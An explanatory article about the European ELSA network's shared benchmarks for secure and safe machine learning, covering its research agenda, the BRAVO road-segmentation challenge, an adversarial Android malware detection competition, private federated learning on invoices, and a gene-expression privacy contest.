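# The ELSA benchmarks: a European attempt to measure secure and safe AI in a common way

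## Why ELSA wanted shared benchmarks, and how the platform is organized

The ELSA benchmarks are public tests of how secure and safe machine-learning systems are. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA) designed them and opened a common website for them in June 2023. ELSA is a research network that the European Union funded from September 2022 to August 2026. The benchmarks cover six areas of application, which ELSA calls use cases: health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document intelligence (the automatic reading of documents). For each use case, ELSA publishes data and scoring rules, and outside teams can enter competitions.

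ELSA wanted shared benchmarks because results from different research groups are hard to compare. Suppose two groups each present a robust detector for malicious apps. One group tested its detector on apps from 2018, against an attacker who could make small changes to an app but knew nothing about the model. The other used apps from 2022 and an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and it counted errors differently. Even if both groups reported their results accurately, readers couldn't tell from the papers which detector is safer. Privacy claims have the same problem. If a hospital reports that its model leaks no patient data, readers can't judge the claim without knowing which attacks the hospital tried.

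A benchmark removes such differences by giving researchers a fixed task, with data, rules and metrics, on which to compare methods. A competition is a benchmark that the organisers open to outside teams for a set period, with a ranking at the end. For security, the rules also need a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker knows and can do. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when something disturbs its inputs, such as an attacker or sun glare on a camera. Many natural disturbances are cases of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) gives the example of a car that learned to recognise street signs in one city on sunny and rainy days, and then has to drive in another city or in snow.

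Robustness tests already existed when ELSA began, but ELSA found that those for autonomous driving were fragmented, with a typical benchmark covering a single type of disturbance, and that tools and testbeds for wider evaluation were scarce.

### The argument of the research agenda

*Facing the Grand Challenges* is ELSA's Strategic Research Agenda, a 52-page document dated 31 August 2023. Its editors were Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, Antti Honkela of the University of Helsinki and Dimosthenis Karatzas of the Computer Vision Center near Barcelona. They built it from three earlier reports, one for each of ELSA's "grand challenges". The first challenge, technical robustness and safety, concerns systems that keep working under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. The second,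 robust private collaborative learning, concerns training a model on many parties' data without exposing the people in it or letting a malicious party sabotage the result. The third, human agency and oversight, covers models that people can understand and control, and the law and governance around them.

A machine learning model f receives an input x and should return the correct answer y. Training normally looks for the model with the smallest expected loss, which is the average of the error ℓ(f(x), y) over inputs like those in the training data. This is a sensible aim when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. If a malware detector misses one malicious file in a hundred, an attacker who finds one of the missed files and sends only that file will get through every time. Security therefore depends on the worst case, which is the largest value of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over every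 change δ the attacker can make. ELSA adds that such worst-case learning problems are often harder and often need different methods.

The formula also shows why the editors put the threat model first. Unless researchers specify which changes δ the attacker can make, the maximum has no definite value and "robust" has no definite meaning. Researchers who skip this step tend to work by rule of thumb, in a cycle where defences are published, broken and patched. ELSA calls this an "arms race" and objects that any promise of trustworthiness lasts only until the next successful attack. If the attacker's capabilities are fixed in advance, researchers can try to rule out a whole class of attacks permanently. Threat modelling comes from cybersecurity, as does the risk analysis that accompanies it. Because absolute security is often unattainable, designers use risk analysis to decide which threats are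 relevant enough to need protection.

The network therefore prefers formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that a property holds. For example, a certifiably robust classifier comes with a proof that no disturbance within a stated limit can change its prediction. Byzantine-resilient methods allow several parties to train a model together even when a certain number of them misbehave arbitrarily. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation releases, and the limit holds against any future attacker.

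ELSA does not regard these guarantees as a "silver bullet". Each proof covers only the attacker described in its assumptions, who may not resemble a real one, so the editors still want researchers to study practical attacks. Certification also fails to scale to complex neural networks, and it works only for disturbances that can be described mathematically. Researchers can limit how much each pixel of an image may change, but a dirty lens or an unfamiliar street is much harder to express as a formula. A system with the desired guarantee would also often perform its main task too badly to be useful.

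Extensive and systematic testing is the "next best option" in the agenda. ELSA admits that no amount of testing can cover every case, such as every traffic situation a self-driving car may encounter. Tests against attackers also usually overestimate robustness. An attack may fail because the model is strong or because the attack is weak, and the result looks the same. According to the agenda, the techniques for testing complex models sometimes fail silently and leave a false sense of security.

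If researchers have to rely on testing, they can at least use the same tests, and ELSA describes its grand challenges as "measured by Benchmarks". A common benchmark holds the data, the threat model and the metric constant, so a gap between two scores has to come from the methods. A good score still does not prove that a method is secure. The ranking is valid only for the attacks and conditions that the organisers chose, and a stronger attack could overturn it, so the arms race between attackers and defenders continues.

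Another reason to measure everything on one task is that making a model more robust or private usually reduces its accuracy. A team could get an excellent robustness score with a model that does its actual job poorly, and readers can see that trade-off only if both scores come from the same data. ELSA also points out that the desirable properties can conflict with each other, as robustness can with fairness and privacy with transparency.

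The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when the editors wrote, added to the demand for shared benchmarks. The draft sorted applications by the harm they might cause. Developers of high-risk systems, such as medical devices or recruitment software, would have to meet requirements on equality, transparency, robustness, safety and security, and their systems would need a conformity assessment in advance. But ELSA said it was "still unclear" how to assess robustness in practice, because formal methods did not scale and empirical ones were too optimistic. Shared tests would clearly help with such an assessment, although ELSA set no benchmark score that would count as compliance. The editors were also wary of how much the draft relied on technical standards and certification from non-state bodies, because they considered the efficacy and legitimacy of those mechanisms unknown.

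### The network and its funding

ELSA started on 1 September 2022, led by Mario Fritz and coordinated by CISPA, a research centre in Saarbrücken. It grew out of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a network of machine-learning researchers that dates from 2018. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, ELLIS connected more than 100 organisations when ELSA applied for its grant. ELSA copied ELLIS's structure of research programmes, local research units and a programme for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

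ELSA's 26 founding partners were twenty research institutions and six companies in eight countries. Fifteen more partners joined later, including eleven ELLIS units. Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members* puts the total after this expansion at over 40 institutions. ELLIS Freiburg, one of the new partners, counts 47 network partners in *What is ELSA?*.

The sources disagree about the budget only because they count different things. Research.fi's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, an entry in a Finnish register of research funding, records an EU grant of 7,434,059 euros, which PAL Robotics, one of the founding companies, rounds to 7.4 million. Computer Vision Center's *Kick-off meeting of the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* gives 10 million euros for the whole project. That total includes about 2.5 million euros from the United Kingdom and Switzerland,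 as Theobald explained at the launch (*10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center*). The register is consistent with this, since it shows no EU money for the four British and three Swiss partners, and the amounts for the other nineteen add up to the full grant. CISPA received 3.4 million euros of the grant, nearly half.

The project was due to end in August 2025. In its first report to the European Commission, which covered the period up to February 2024, ELSA asked for at least one more year. Engel (2025) announced in June 2025, in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*, that the Commission had agreed to twelve months. The extension seems to have come without new EU money, since the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project* page lists the new end date with the old amount of 7.43 million euros. Engel names the benchmarks as one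 of four pillars that the extra year was meant to stabilise, along with the research, the grants for start-ups and a travel fund.

In the agenda's catalogue entry, ELSA (2023) also promised constant updates to the document. Angelov's April 2026 slides on the project, *ELSA*, still listed an update for 2025 (Angelov, 2026).

### How the platform works

ELSA had six work packages. The first three follow the grand challenges, and Biggio, Honkela and Angelov led them, as CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024) records. Work package 4 covers the use cases and benchmarks, and the remaining two cover communication, funding calls and administration.

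ELSA's partners first met in Barcelona on 10–12 October 2022 and spent the second day in a workshop on defining the project's six use cases. These were to serve as a "yardstick" for progress, according to *ELSA network celebrates official launch in Barcelona* (Jahke, 2022). CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, ELSA's own report to the Commission, says that work package 4 also held a workshop to settle the benchmark framework and the specifications of each use case, and to align both with the research plans of the first three packages. The use cases were also meant to inform that research. CORDIS lists among the project's deliverables a detailed analysis of the use cases, whose specifications and requirements researchers in the first three packages were to take as input.

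The website has been online since June 2023, two months before the date on the agenda. A team registers to get access to the data and instructions for the competition it wants to enter. It downloads them, develops its method on its own computers and submits its solution through the site. The organisers evaluate the submission using that competition's metrics, and the result appears on a leader board. ELSA promised real-time leader boards for every running competition in a call for start-ups that the University of Girona posted in spring 2023. The call also offered small companies up to 60,000 euros for six months of work, and they could propose building a new benchmark, among other things.

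Entrants in all six areas use the same entry point and follow the same procedure. The data, metrics and any threat model differ between use cases, and each competition has its own ranking. By February 2024 every use case had published datasets and metrics, but CORDIS mentions only one competition and three workshops in preparation or under way.

Theobald (2024), in *Successful year for ELSA network*, gave two reasons for the site: the network should make measurable progress, and its research should stay connected to real needs. The second reason explains why an academic partner and a company lead each use case together (see the following table). The tasks and leaders in the table come from ELLIS Freiburg, and the assignment to grand challenges comes from ELSA.

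| Use case | Task | Academic and industry lead | Grand challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Analyse genomic and clinical data from across Europe while protecting patients' privacy | European Molecular Biology Laboratory; NVIDIA | Robust private collaborative learning |
| Autonomous driving | Perceive road scenes reliably under unexpected conditions | Max Planck Society; Valeo | Technical robustness and safety |
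| Robotics | Learn safely from human demonstration while protecting personal data | KTH Royal Institute of Technology; PAL Robotics | Robust private collaborative learning; human agency and oversight |
| Multimedia | Detect deepfakes and manipulated media | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia; Leonardo | Human agency and oversight |
| Cybersecurity | Detect malware as threats evolve | National Interuniversity Consortium for Informatics (CINI); Pluribus One | Technical robustness and safety |
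| Document intelligence | Answer questions about sensitive documents while preserving privacy | Computer Vision Center; Yooz | Robust private collaborative learning |

The companies work in the fields they help to test. Valeo supplies driver-assistance technology to car makers, and PAL Robotics contributes its own robot, TIAGo, to the experiments. Biggio, who leads the robustness work package, co-founded the cybersecurity company Pluribus One. The companies' involvement keeps the tasks close to practice, but it also means that some of the people who set the tests have a professional stake in the methods being tested.

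The Computer Vision Center appears to run the site, although ELSA's report to the Commission credits work package 4 and names no single partner as the operator. Four of the agenda's five editors were the coordinator and the leaders of the first three work packages, and the fifth was Karatzas of the Computer Vision Center. The only scientific package without a named leader is the one for use cases and benchmarks, which suggests that he led it. The center also organised the Barcelona meeting with CISPA, and its share of the EU grant, 532,291 euros, was the largest after CISPA's. None of this proves that the center runs the site, and the register does not break the grant down by task.

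No use case is devoted to chatbots or large language models. The partners settled on their six areas in October 2022, some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the 2024 assembly, Angelov said they could not have entirely foreseen the timing of such developments when they conceived the project. ELSA later added a competition on language models.

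## Measuring robustness: road scenes and Android malware

Formal proofs do not scale to complex models, and attack-based tests tend to overestimate robustness. ELSA therefore proposed a "what-if analysis" in its agenda, in which developers list the threats and unusual situations a model might face and test the model on each. The list should include out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. These include artificial inputs that an attacker has optimised to mislead the model and natural ones, such as an unknown object on the road. Natural OOD inputs take a long time to collect, and it is often hard to tell whether an input is OOD. ELSA's researchers also built debugging tools that find common faults in the attacks themselves.

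Two ELSA benchmarks measure robustness. The driving benchmark, BRAVO, covers bad weather, dirty lenses and unknown objects. The Android malware benchmark covers deliberate attacks and gradual changes in software.

### Road scenes: the BRAVO Challenge

BRAVO tests semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Researchers at valeo.ai, part of the company that co-leads the driving use case, organised the 2024 edition. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. ELSA had also planned to test object detection, which draws boxes around objects, but the 2024 challenge covered only segmentation.

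The *BRAVO Challenge* of the Uncertainty Quantification for Computer Vision (UNCV) workshop required models to use the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes. Teams could submit results from 1 July to 23 August 2024 and had to make their models and code accessible. The organisers built the test data from six subsets, two with real photographs and four with altered Cityscapes images.

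| Subset | Content |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Real scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night |
| SMIYC | Real scenes with objects that rarely appear on roads |
| Synrain | 500 images with artificial raindrops on the lens |
| Synobjs | 656 images with artificial objects from 26 unknown classes |
| Synflare | 308 images with artificial light flares |
| Outofcontext | 329 images with random backgrounds for road and pavement |

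None of the six subsets contains an attack. Vu and colleagues write that autonomous vehicles must be "provably robust to adversarial attacks", but a BRAVO score does not measure such robustness.

The challenge had two tracks. In the first, teams could train only on Cityscapes. In the second, they could add up to six other datasets, including images of Indian roads and scenes from a video game. The organisers wanted to see whether more varied training data makes a model more robust.

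A segmentation model gives each pixel a label and a confidence, and BRAVO scores both. The semantic score S combines six metrics on pixels that show familiar things:

- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures accuracy. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the model correctly assigns to the class by the number that belong to it according to either the model or the true labels. The result is then averaged over the classes.
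- Expected calibration error measures calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is 90% confident about a group of pixels and only 70% of them are correct, the error for that group is 20 points.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct pixel has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 50%.
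- FPR@95 is a false positive rate. It uses the confidence threshold that 95% of the correct pixels pass, and gives the share of wrong pixels that pass it too.
- AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error measure how well high confidence picks out correct pixels and how well low confidence picks out errors.

mIoU is the only metric in the semantic score that ignores the model's confidence, so the score depends mostly on how well that confidence reflects whether the model's predictions are correct. The OOD score O combines three similar metrics, which measure how well low confidence identifies the pixels of unknown objects. It uses only the two subsets that contain such objects.

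Both scores are harmonic means of their metrics, after a reversal of the metrics for which lower is better. The BRAVO Index, which decides the ranking, is in turn the harmonic mean of the two scores:

BRAVO Index = 2SO / (S + O)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. PhyFea, an entry in the first track, had a semantic score of 66.3 and an OOD score of 22.5. Its index is 2 × 66.3 × 22.5 / 88.8 = 33.6, whereas a plain average would give 44.4. Even a perfect semantic score of 100 would have raised the index only to 36.7. This is a defensible choice for a car, because recognising familiar objects very well doesn't help much if the model misses an unfamiliar one in the car's lane. RbA, one of the organisers' baselines (existing methods run for comparison), had a semantic score of 27.7 and an OOD score of 59.2. It ranks above PhyFea on the index, with 37.7 against 33.6, but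 would rank below it on a plain average, with 43.5 against 44.4. The teams themselves would finish in the same order with a plain average in both tracks.

The challenge received nearly 100 submissions. The results list only four teams in the first track and three in the second, so most submissions must have been repeated attempts by the same teams. A team from Eindhoven University of Technology won the first track with an index of 77.9. The second-place team scored 61.2, and the best baseline scored 47.1.

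The best index in the second track was only 62.6, and Vu and colleagues call this lack of gain from extra training datasets the most surprising collective finding. Two methods, PixOOD and Ensemble, appear in both tracks, and neither reached a higher index in the second. Ensemble's best index fell from 61.1 to 58.8 and PixOOD's from 61.2 to 60.8, although PixOOD's best versions seem to have differed between the tracks. This is better evidence than the gap between the two winners, which were different models from different teams. ELSA had wanted to compare models "trained on identical datasets", but the models in the first track had the same final training and very different earlier training. The Eindhoven team, for example, started from DINOv2, a vision model already trained on a vast image collection, and trained it further on Cityscapes. The earlier training made a large difference. In the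 team's tests, a small version of DINOv2 reached an index of 69.9, while a network of the same size first trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K collection reached 54.1.

Across all submissions, the semantic and OOD scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). In one experiment, the Eindhoven team replaced its largest model's simple final layer, which turns internal features into pixel labels, with a more elaborate one called Mask2Former. The OOD score rose from 83.4 to 92.1 and accuracy improved slightly, but the semantic score fell from 70.0 to 49.7 because the model's confidence on familiar pixels became much less reliable. A benchmark that measured only accuracy, or only the detection of unknown objects, would have ranked this version above the original. This supports ELSA's decision to combine tests that earlier benchmarks had kept separate.

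The semantic score also has a weakness, because it can penalise a model for making few mistakes. More accurate models tended to do worse on AUPR-Error, possibly just because rarer errors are harder to find, as the Eindhoven team suggested. The winning model had an mIoU of 76.7 and an AUPR-Error of 40.0, whereas the ImageNet-1K model had an mIoU of 44.9 and an AUPR-Error of 54.7. AUPR-Error was also the winner's lowest result among the six metrics, and the lowest value has the most influence on a harmonic mean.

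A BRAVO workshop on 3 October 2023 included a half-hour slot for a BRAVO Challenge. *The Robust Semantic Segmentation UNCV2023 Challenge Results* (2023) covers a separate contest on another driving dataset, MUAD. The UNCV workshop's 2025 *BRAVO Challenge* opened on 1 May, kept both existing tracks and added a third for models that train on synthetic images.

### Android malware: attacks

The cybersecurity benchmark tests whether a machine-learning detector can tell malicious Android apps from harmless ones. Its competition was part of SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning held in Denmark on 9–11 April 2025, according to ELLIS's *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* lists the organisers as Angelo Sotgiu, Maura Pintor, Ambra Demontis and Battista Biggio, all of whom work at the University of Cagliari and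 the Italian consortium CINI.

Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The detectors could examine an app's files but not run the app, and they could not use lists of known malware. The test data for the two tracks on attacks consisted of 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. ELSA counted an app as malicious if at least ten engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and excluded the rest. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the ambiguous apps that a detector would have to judge in practice.

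In the first track, the attacker changes a list of features that describes the app. The features come from DREBIN, a 2014 detection method that records details including the permissions an app requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses it contains. Each app becomes a vector x of 1,461,078 zeros and ones. The attacker looks for a changed vector x′ that the detector accepts as harmless and differs from x in at most 25, 50 or 100 places. Some features can only be added, because removing them could break the app. Even with this restriction, there may be no working app that matches the changed vector.

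The second track closes that gap by changing the app itself, for example by injecting a permission or disguising the name of a component. The software first tries each change and discards those that damage the app. The attacker does not know the model or its features. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) gives the limit on the attacker's changes as 100 features, whereas ELSA's instructions define it by the amount of injected data.

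Both attacks use a genetic algorithm. It starts with many random sets of changes, drawn largely from features of harmless apps, and uses the detector to get a malware score for each. It keeps the sets with the lowest scores, swaps some changes between them and adds a few random new ones. This repeats until the detector classifies the app as harmless or the algorithm reaches its limit.

To qualify for these two tracks, a detector must raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless apps. Without this cap, a detector could win by flagging every app. The winner is the qualifying detector that still catches the largest share of malware after 100 changes.

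The following table shows the main results. Figures for the attack tracks are percentages of malware detected, and the last column gives a score for the third track, which covers change over time. All the figures come from the DeepTrust paper, by the team that built the winning detector.

| Detector | No attack | Track 1, 25 changes | Track 1, 100 changes | Track 2, 100 changes | Track 3, score over time |
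|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 43.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 (unofficial) | 0.78 |
| SecSVM (baseline) | 75.4 | 15.0 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 0.77 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.76 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 35.8 | 0.62 |
| DREBIN (baseline) | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.79 |

DREBIN's results show that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to security. With no attack, it caught almost as much malware as the winner. When 25 of nearly 1.5 million features were changed, it caught 6 of the 1,250 malicious apps. DeepTrust did far better than the others but still missed four out of five malicious apps after 100 changes.

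C-PCT had the best official result in the second track, at 35.8%. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues later ran their own detector, DeepTrust, on the track unofficially. It scored 77.7%, and they found that the attack barely affected it. Their introduction gives its advantage over C-PCT as 217%, but 77.7 is 2.17 times 35.8, so the advantage is 117%, as their results section says.

DeepTrust uses two neural networks to detect malware. The first was trained on apps with up to 100 changed features, and DeepTrust flags any app that it scores at 0.78 or higher. The second network, which was trained against weaker attacks and raises fewer false alarms, scores the remaining apps, and DeepTrust flags those that score at least 0.5. If the second score is lower, an anomaly detector determines whether to accept that result. If the detector rejects it, DeepTrust returns to the first network's score and flags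 the app if that score is at least 0.5. The attacker sees only one score and cannot tell which network produced it, and changes that evade one network may not work against the other.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested this idea by combining an attack-trained network with an ordinary one. With 25 changes, the attack-trained network alone caught 31.4% of malware, averaging the two networks' scores caught 21.3%, and the step-by-step arrangement caught 40.1%. With 100 changes, the arrangement caught only slightly more than the single network, 10.6% against 10.0%. It also raised more false alarms, 1.7% against 1.1%, which may explain part of the gain at 25 changes.

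A stronger attacker might get past DeepTrust more often than these results suggest. ELSA's instructions for the first track describe an attacker who knows "the model itself", but the genetic algorithm uses only the model's scores, which DeepTrust makes hard to follow. An attacker with full knowledge could target each network directly. Entrants also ran the attack code on their own computers before submitting, so they could adapt their defences to the exact attack used for the ranking. In practice, the attacker usually has the advantage, because they can study a finished detector. The agenda's warning about optimistic tests therefore applies to ELSA's own benchmark, and the 19.9% is best read as an upper limit for this threat model. Beyond ELSA, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) argue in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* that what researchers know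 about such defences is limited because they lack thorough evaluation frameworks for data made of zeros and ones.

There were few entrants. Every detector in the table came from the organisers' circle except DeepTrust and the baseline DREBIN, which other researchers developed. Demontis and Biggio helped develop SecSVM, Pintor and Biggio helped develop SVM-CB, and Sotgiu, Pintor and Biggio helped develop C-PCT. An outside team could have submitted one of these published methods, and the origin of a version of DREBIN with fewer features in the third track is unclear, so DeepTrust is the only entry that certainly came from outside. In the second track, no official entry is certain to have come from outside, and a method by three of the organisers came first.

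### Android malware: change over time

Detectors also get worse over time even when nobody targets them, as new kinds of malware appear and ordinary apps change. The third track measures this drift with four rounds of test apps from 2020 to mid-2022. Each round has 25,000 apps, one in ten of them malicious. The rounds appear to overlap, each covering a year and starting six months after the previous one.

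For each round, the organisers compute the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). They then combine the rounds into the Area Under Time (AUT), a metric from TESSERACT. McFadden, Kan and colleagues, in *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, describe TESSERACT as an open-source framework for testing malware classifiers realistically over time. If f(k) is the F1 score in round k and there are N rounds, then

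AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, where k runs from 1 to N − 1.

AUT is the area under the line that joins the scores, divided by the length of the period. Suppose a detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.75. A detector that scored 0.75 in every round would have the same AUT without declining. AUT therefore measures a detector's average performance over the whole period, and readers need the separate scores to see how quickly it declined.

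DREBIN came first with an AUT of 0.79, just ahead of DeepTrust with 0.78. ELSA had hoped to learn from this benchmark whether protection against attacks also helps against drift, and these results give little sign that it does. DREBIN, the best detector over time, caught nothing after 100 changes in the first track, and DeepTrust's large lead under attack brought it no advantage here. SVM-CB was designed for drift, limiting the influence of features that become unreliable over time, but it still finished behind DREBIN. However, DeepTrust's second place suggests that a detector can become much harder to attack without ageing noticeably faster.

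The rules allow training only on apps from 2017 to 2019, so the track shows how a detector's performance changes over time if nobody updates it. Antivirus companies do update their detectors, but an update can make a detector miss malware it used to catch. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem on three datasets, including ELSA's, and found that updated detectors missed up to 3–6% of the malware they had caught before. Average scores such as F1 can hide these losses, because the updated detector may catch enough new malware to make up for them. For example, two updates can both leave accuracy unchanged even though one introduces errors on 10% of the samples and the other on 30%.

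Their remedy, which C-PCT also uses, is to penalise the new model during training when its output differs from the old model's, with extra weight on samples that the old model classified correctly. It cut these losses by up to half and kept detection competitive in most cases. C-PCT came last in the third track, perhaps partly because its main strength is consistency between updates, which the competition did not test.

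## Measuring privacy and human oversight

Stronger privacy usually means lower accuracy, and developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. A privacy method's performance is therefore a curve showing its accuracy at each level of privacy, rather than a single score. The curves of two methods can cross, so one method may be better for a hospital that needs strict privacy and the other for a company that needs less.

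To rank methods, organisers must either fix the accuracy and compare privacy, or fix the privacy and compare accuracy. ELSA prefers to fix the privacy, because it can treat legal privacy requirements as a hard limit. But the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't express that limit as a number, so organisers still have to choose one.

### Differential privacy and attacks

Differential privacy provides such a number. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain person's data. A randomised computation M, such as training a model with added noise, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

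Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Lower values mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the probability of each result would be the same with or without a person's data, and the model would be useless because it could not depend on anyone's data.

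The formula limits membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Let S be all the results that lead the attacker to answer "member". If the attacker wrongly answers "member" for 1% of non-members, they can correctly answer "member" for at most e^ε × 1% + δ of members. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 2.7% for any attacker.

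The limit rises quickly with ε, to about 55% at ε = 4 and more than 99.9% at ε = 8. Mathematicians can often prove a limit below these figures for a particular training method, but an ε of 8 by itself guarantees little privacy.

Testing cannot confirm differential privacy, because the formula has to hold for every possible pair of datasets. ELSA therefore expects each method to come with a mathematical proof. Even so, the program that implements the method may contain a bug or round numbers that the proof treats as exact. Researchers look for such faults with privacy audits, in which they attack the program. If a program supposedly has ε = 1 and an attack with 1% false positives reliably finds 10% of members, the claim is wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim right. A proof gives an upper limit on a method's vulnerability, and an attack gives a lower limit.

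ELSA recommends contests to find the lower limit. "Blue teams" submit methods that protect privacy and "red teams" try to break them. The strongest attackers would watch the training or take part in it, but this is hard to organise because the parties exchange so much data. Letting red teams attack the finished model is much easier, either with full access to its internals (white box) or only by sending it inputs (black box).

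### Invoices: private federated learning

The document benchmark concerns companies that want to train a shared model to read invoices but can't share the invoices. In federated learning, a server sends the current model to several parties, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model, which the server combines before the next round. The documents stay with the clients, but the changes and the finished model can still reveal what was in them. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) makes the same point about models trained this way on genomic data.

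ELSA's researchers ran a competition on this task at NeurIPS 2023, a machine-learning conference. *NeurIPS 2023 Competition* (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024) reports that the data contained 37,669 documents from 6,574 invoice providers, with 336,842 questions and answers about them. The organisers divided the training documents among ten clients, each with different providers. All teams started from the same model, which takes in both the text and the image of a page. The score, ANLS, is 1 for a perfect set of answers and gives partial credit for an answer with a few wrong characters.

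In the first track, which had no privacy requirement, teams had to reduce the data sent between server and clients while staying within 5% of the organisers' baseline score. The baseline sent 44.65 gigabytes and scored 0.8873. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won with 0.38 gigabytes and a score of 0.8566. The team used LoRA, a technique that freezes most of a model and trains a small number of added parameters, so clients have much less to send.

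The winners also found that one client's data was enough to reach the required score of 0.8242. After 16 passes over a single client's documents, their model scored between 0.831 and 0.835 on the validation data. This is a weakness in the track, because a benchmark for collaborative learning should ideally be too hard for a party working alone.

The second track followed the agenda's advice and fixed the privacy level, at ε = 1, 4 and 8 with δ = 0.00001. ELSA had warned in the agenda that protecting a single document is probably too weak, while protecting a very large provider might make learning difficult. The competition protected providers, because an attacker could combine several invoices from the same company. Two datasets therefore counted as neighbours if they differed by all the documents of one provider. A model might also recognise a company from its logo, so the protection had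 to cover images as well as text.

In the organisers' baseline, the server picks two clients in each round, and each client picks 50 providers at random. The client calculates a separate change to the model for each provider and shrinks any change above a fixed size, so that no provider has too much influence. It then sums the changes and adds random noise to hide each provider's contribution. Each round uses up some of the privacy budget, and the organisers set the noise so that the total reaches the chosen ε after the last round.

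| Entry | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragul N and Kutum (winners) | 0.585 | 0.612 | 0.623 |
| Fukami and colleagues | 0.572 | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.483 | 0.502 | 0.513 |

The winners, from Ashoka University in India, also used LoRA. Training needs less noise overall because LoRA changes fewer parameters, and the smaller messages allowed the team to run 30 rounds instead of five without extra communication.

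Differential privacy lowered scores substantially in this competition, and most of the drop came with even the weakest guarantee, ε = 8. The best score without differential privacy was 0.889, and the best at ε = 8 was about 0.27 lower. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 lowered the winners' score by only another 0.04, although it reduces the formula's limit on the attack described above from almost every member to 2.7%. A company that accepts the loss at ε = 8 therefore has little reason not to choose ε = 1.

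Differences between the entries are harder to interpret because they depend partly on tuning. Fukami's team replaced one component of its training method after the deadline and reached 0.592 at ε = 1, slightly above the winning score. The team also improved the organisers' baseline by adjusting its settings.

By 31 May 2024, the competition had 382 registered people or teams, but only 13 submissions in the first track and six in the second. Tobaben and colleagues note that few people have the necessary skills and that even the baselines were hard or impossible to run on consumer hardware. The winners and runners-up had no connection to the organisers, whereas most entries in the malware competition came from people who did.

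Each team in the second track had to submit a proof and its code. Several organisers checked them by hand, concentrating on the steps that limit each provider's influence and add the noise. The organisers didn't run audits or attacks, so the competition established upper limits on leakage but no lower ones. The dataset has a separate part for attackers, and the organisers planned a red-team contest for the SaTML conference in 2025, but no results seem to have appeared. Four of the organisers also worked on *DocMIA* (Nguyen, Kerkouche and colleagues, 2025), which presents membership-inference attacks on document question-answering models. These attacks look for single documents, whereas the competition protected whole providers.

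### Gene-expression data: defenders and attackers

In the health use case, ELSA did run a contest with both sides, the Health Privacy Challenge. It is part of CAMDA, a conference on the analysis of large biological datasets. The first edition ended in Liverpool in July 2025, according to ELLIS's *ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge*, and the second in Washington in July 2026. The use case's stated subject is federated analysis, but the challenge tests synthetic data, which researchers could share in place of patients' records.

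Blue teams build generators that learn from real gene-expression profiles (measurements of how active each gene is) and produce artificial ones. These should preserve biological patterns, such as the differences between cancer types, without revealing who was in the training data. Red teams try to work out whose profiles were used. CAMDA provides one dataset of 1,089 breast cancer patients and another of 4,323 patients across ten cancer types, both covering 978 genes. The data are already public, and the attacks identify only records, not named donors. In 2026 CAMDA also offered a track using data on 1.26 million individual blood cells from 981 donors.

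CAMDA's judges consider a team's place on the leaderboard, the novelty of its method, its biological insights and a written abstract, so the overall winner may not have the best privacy or the most useful data.

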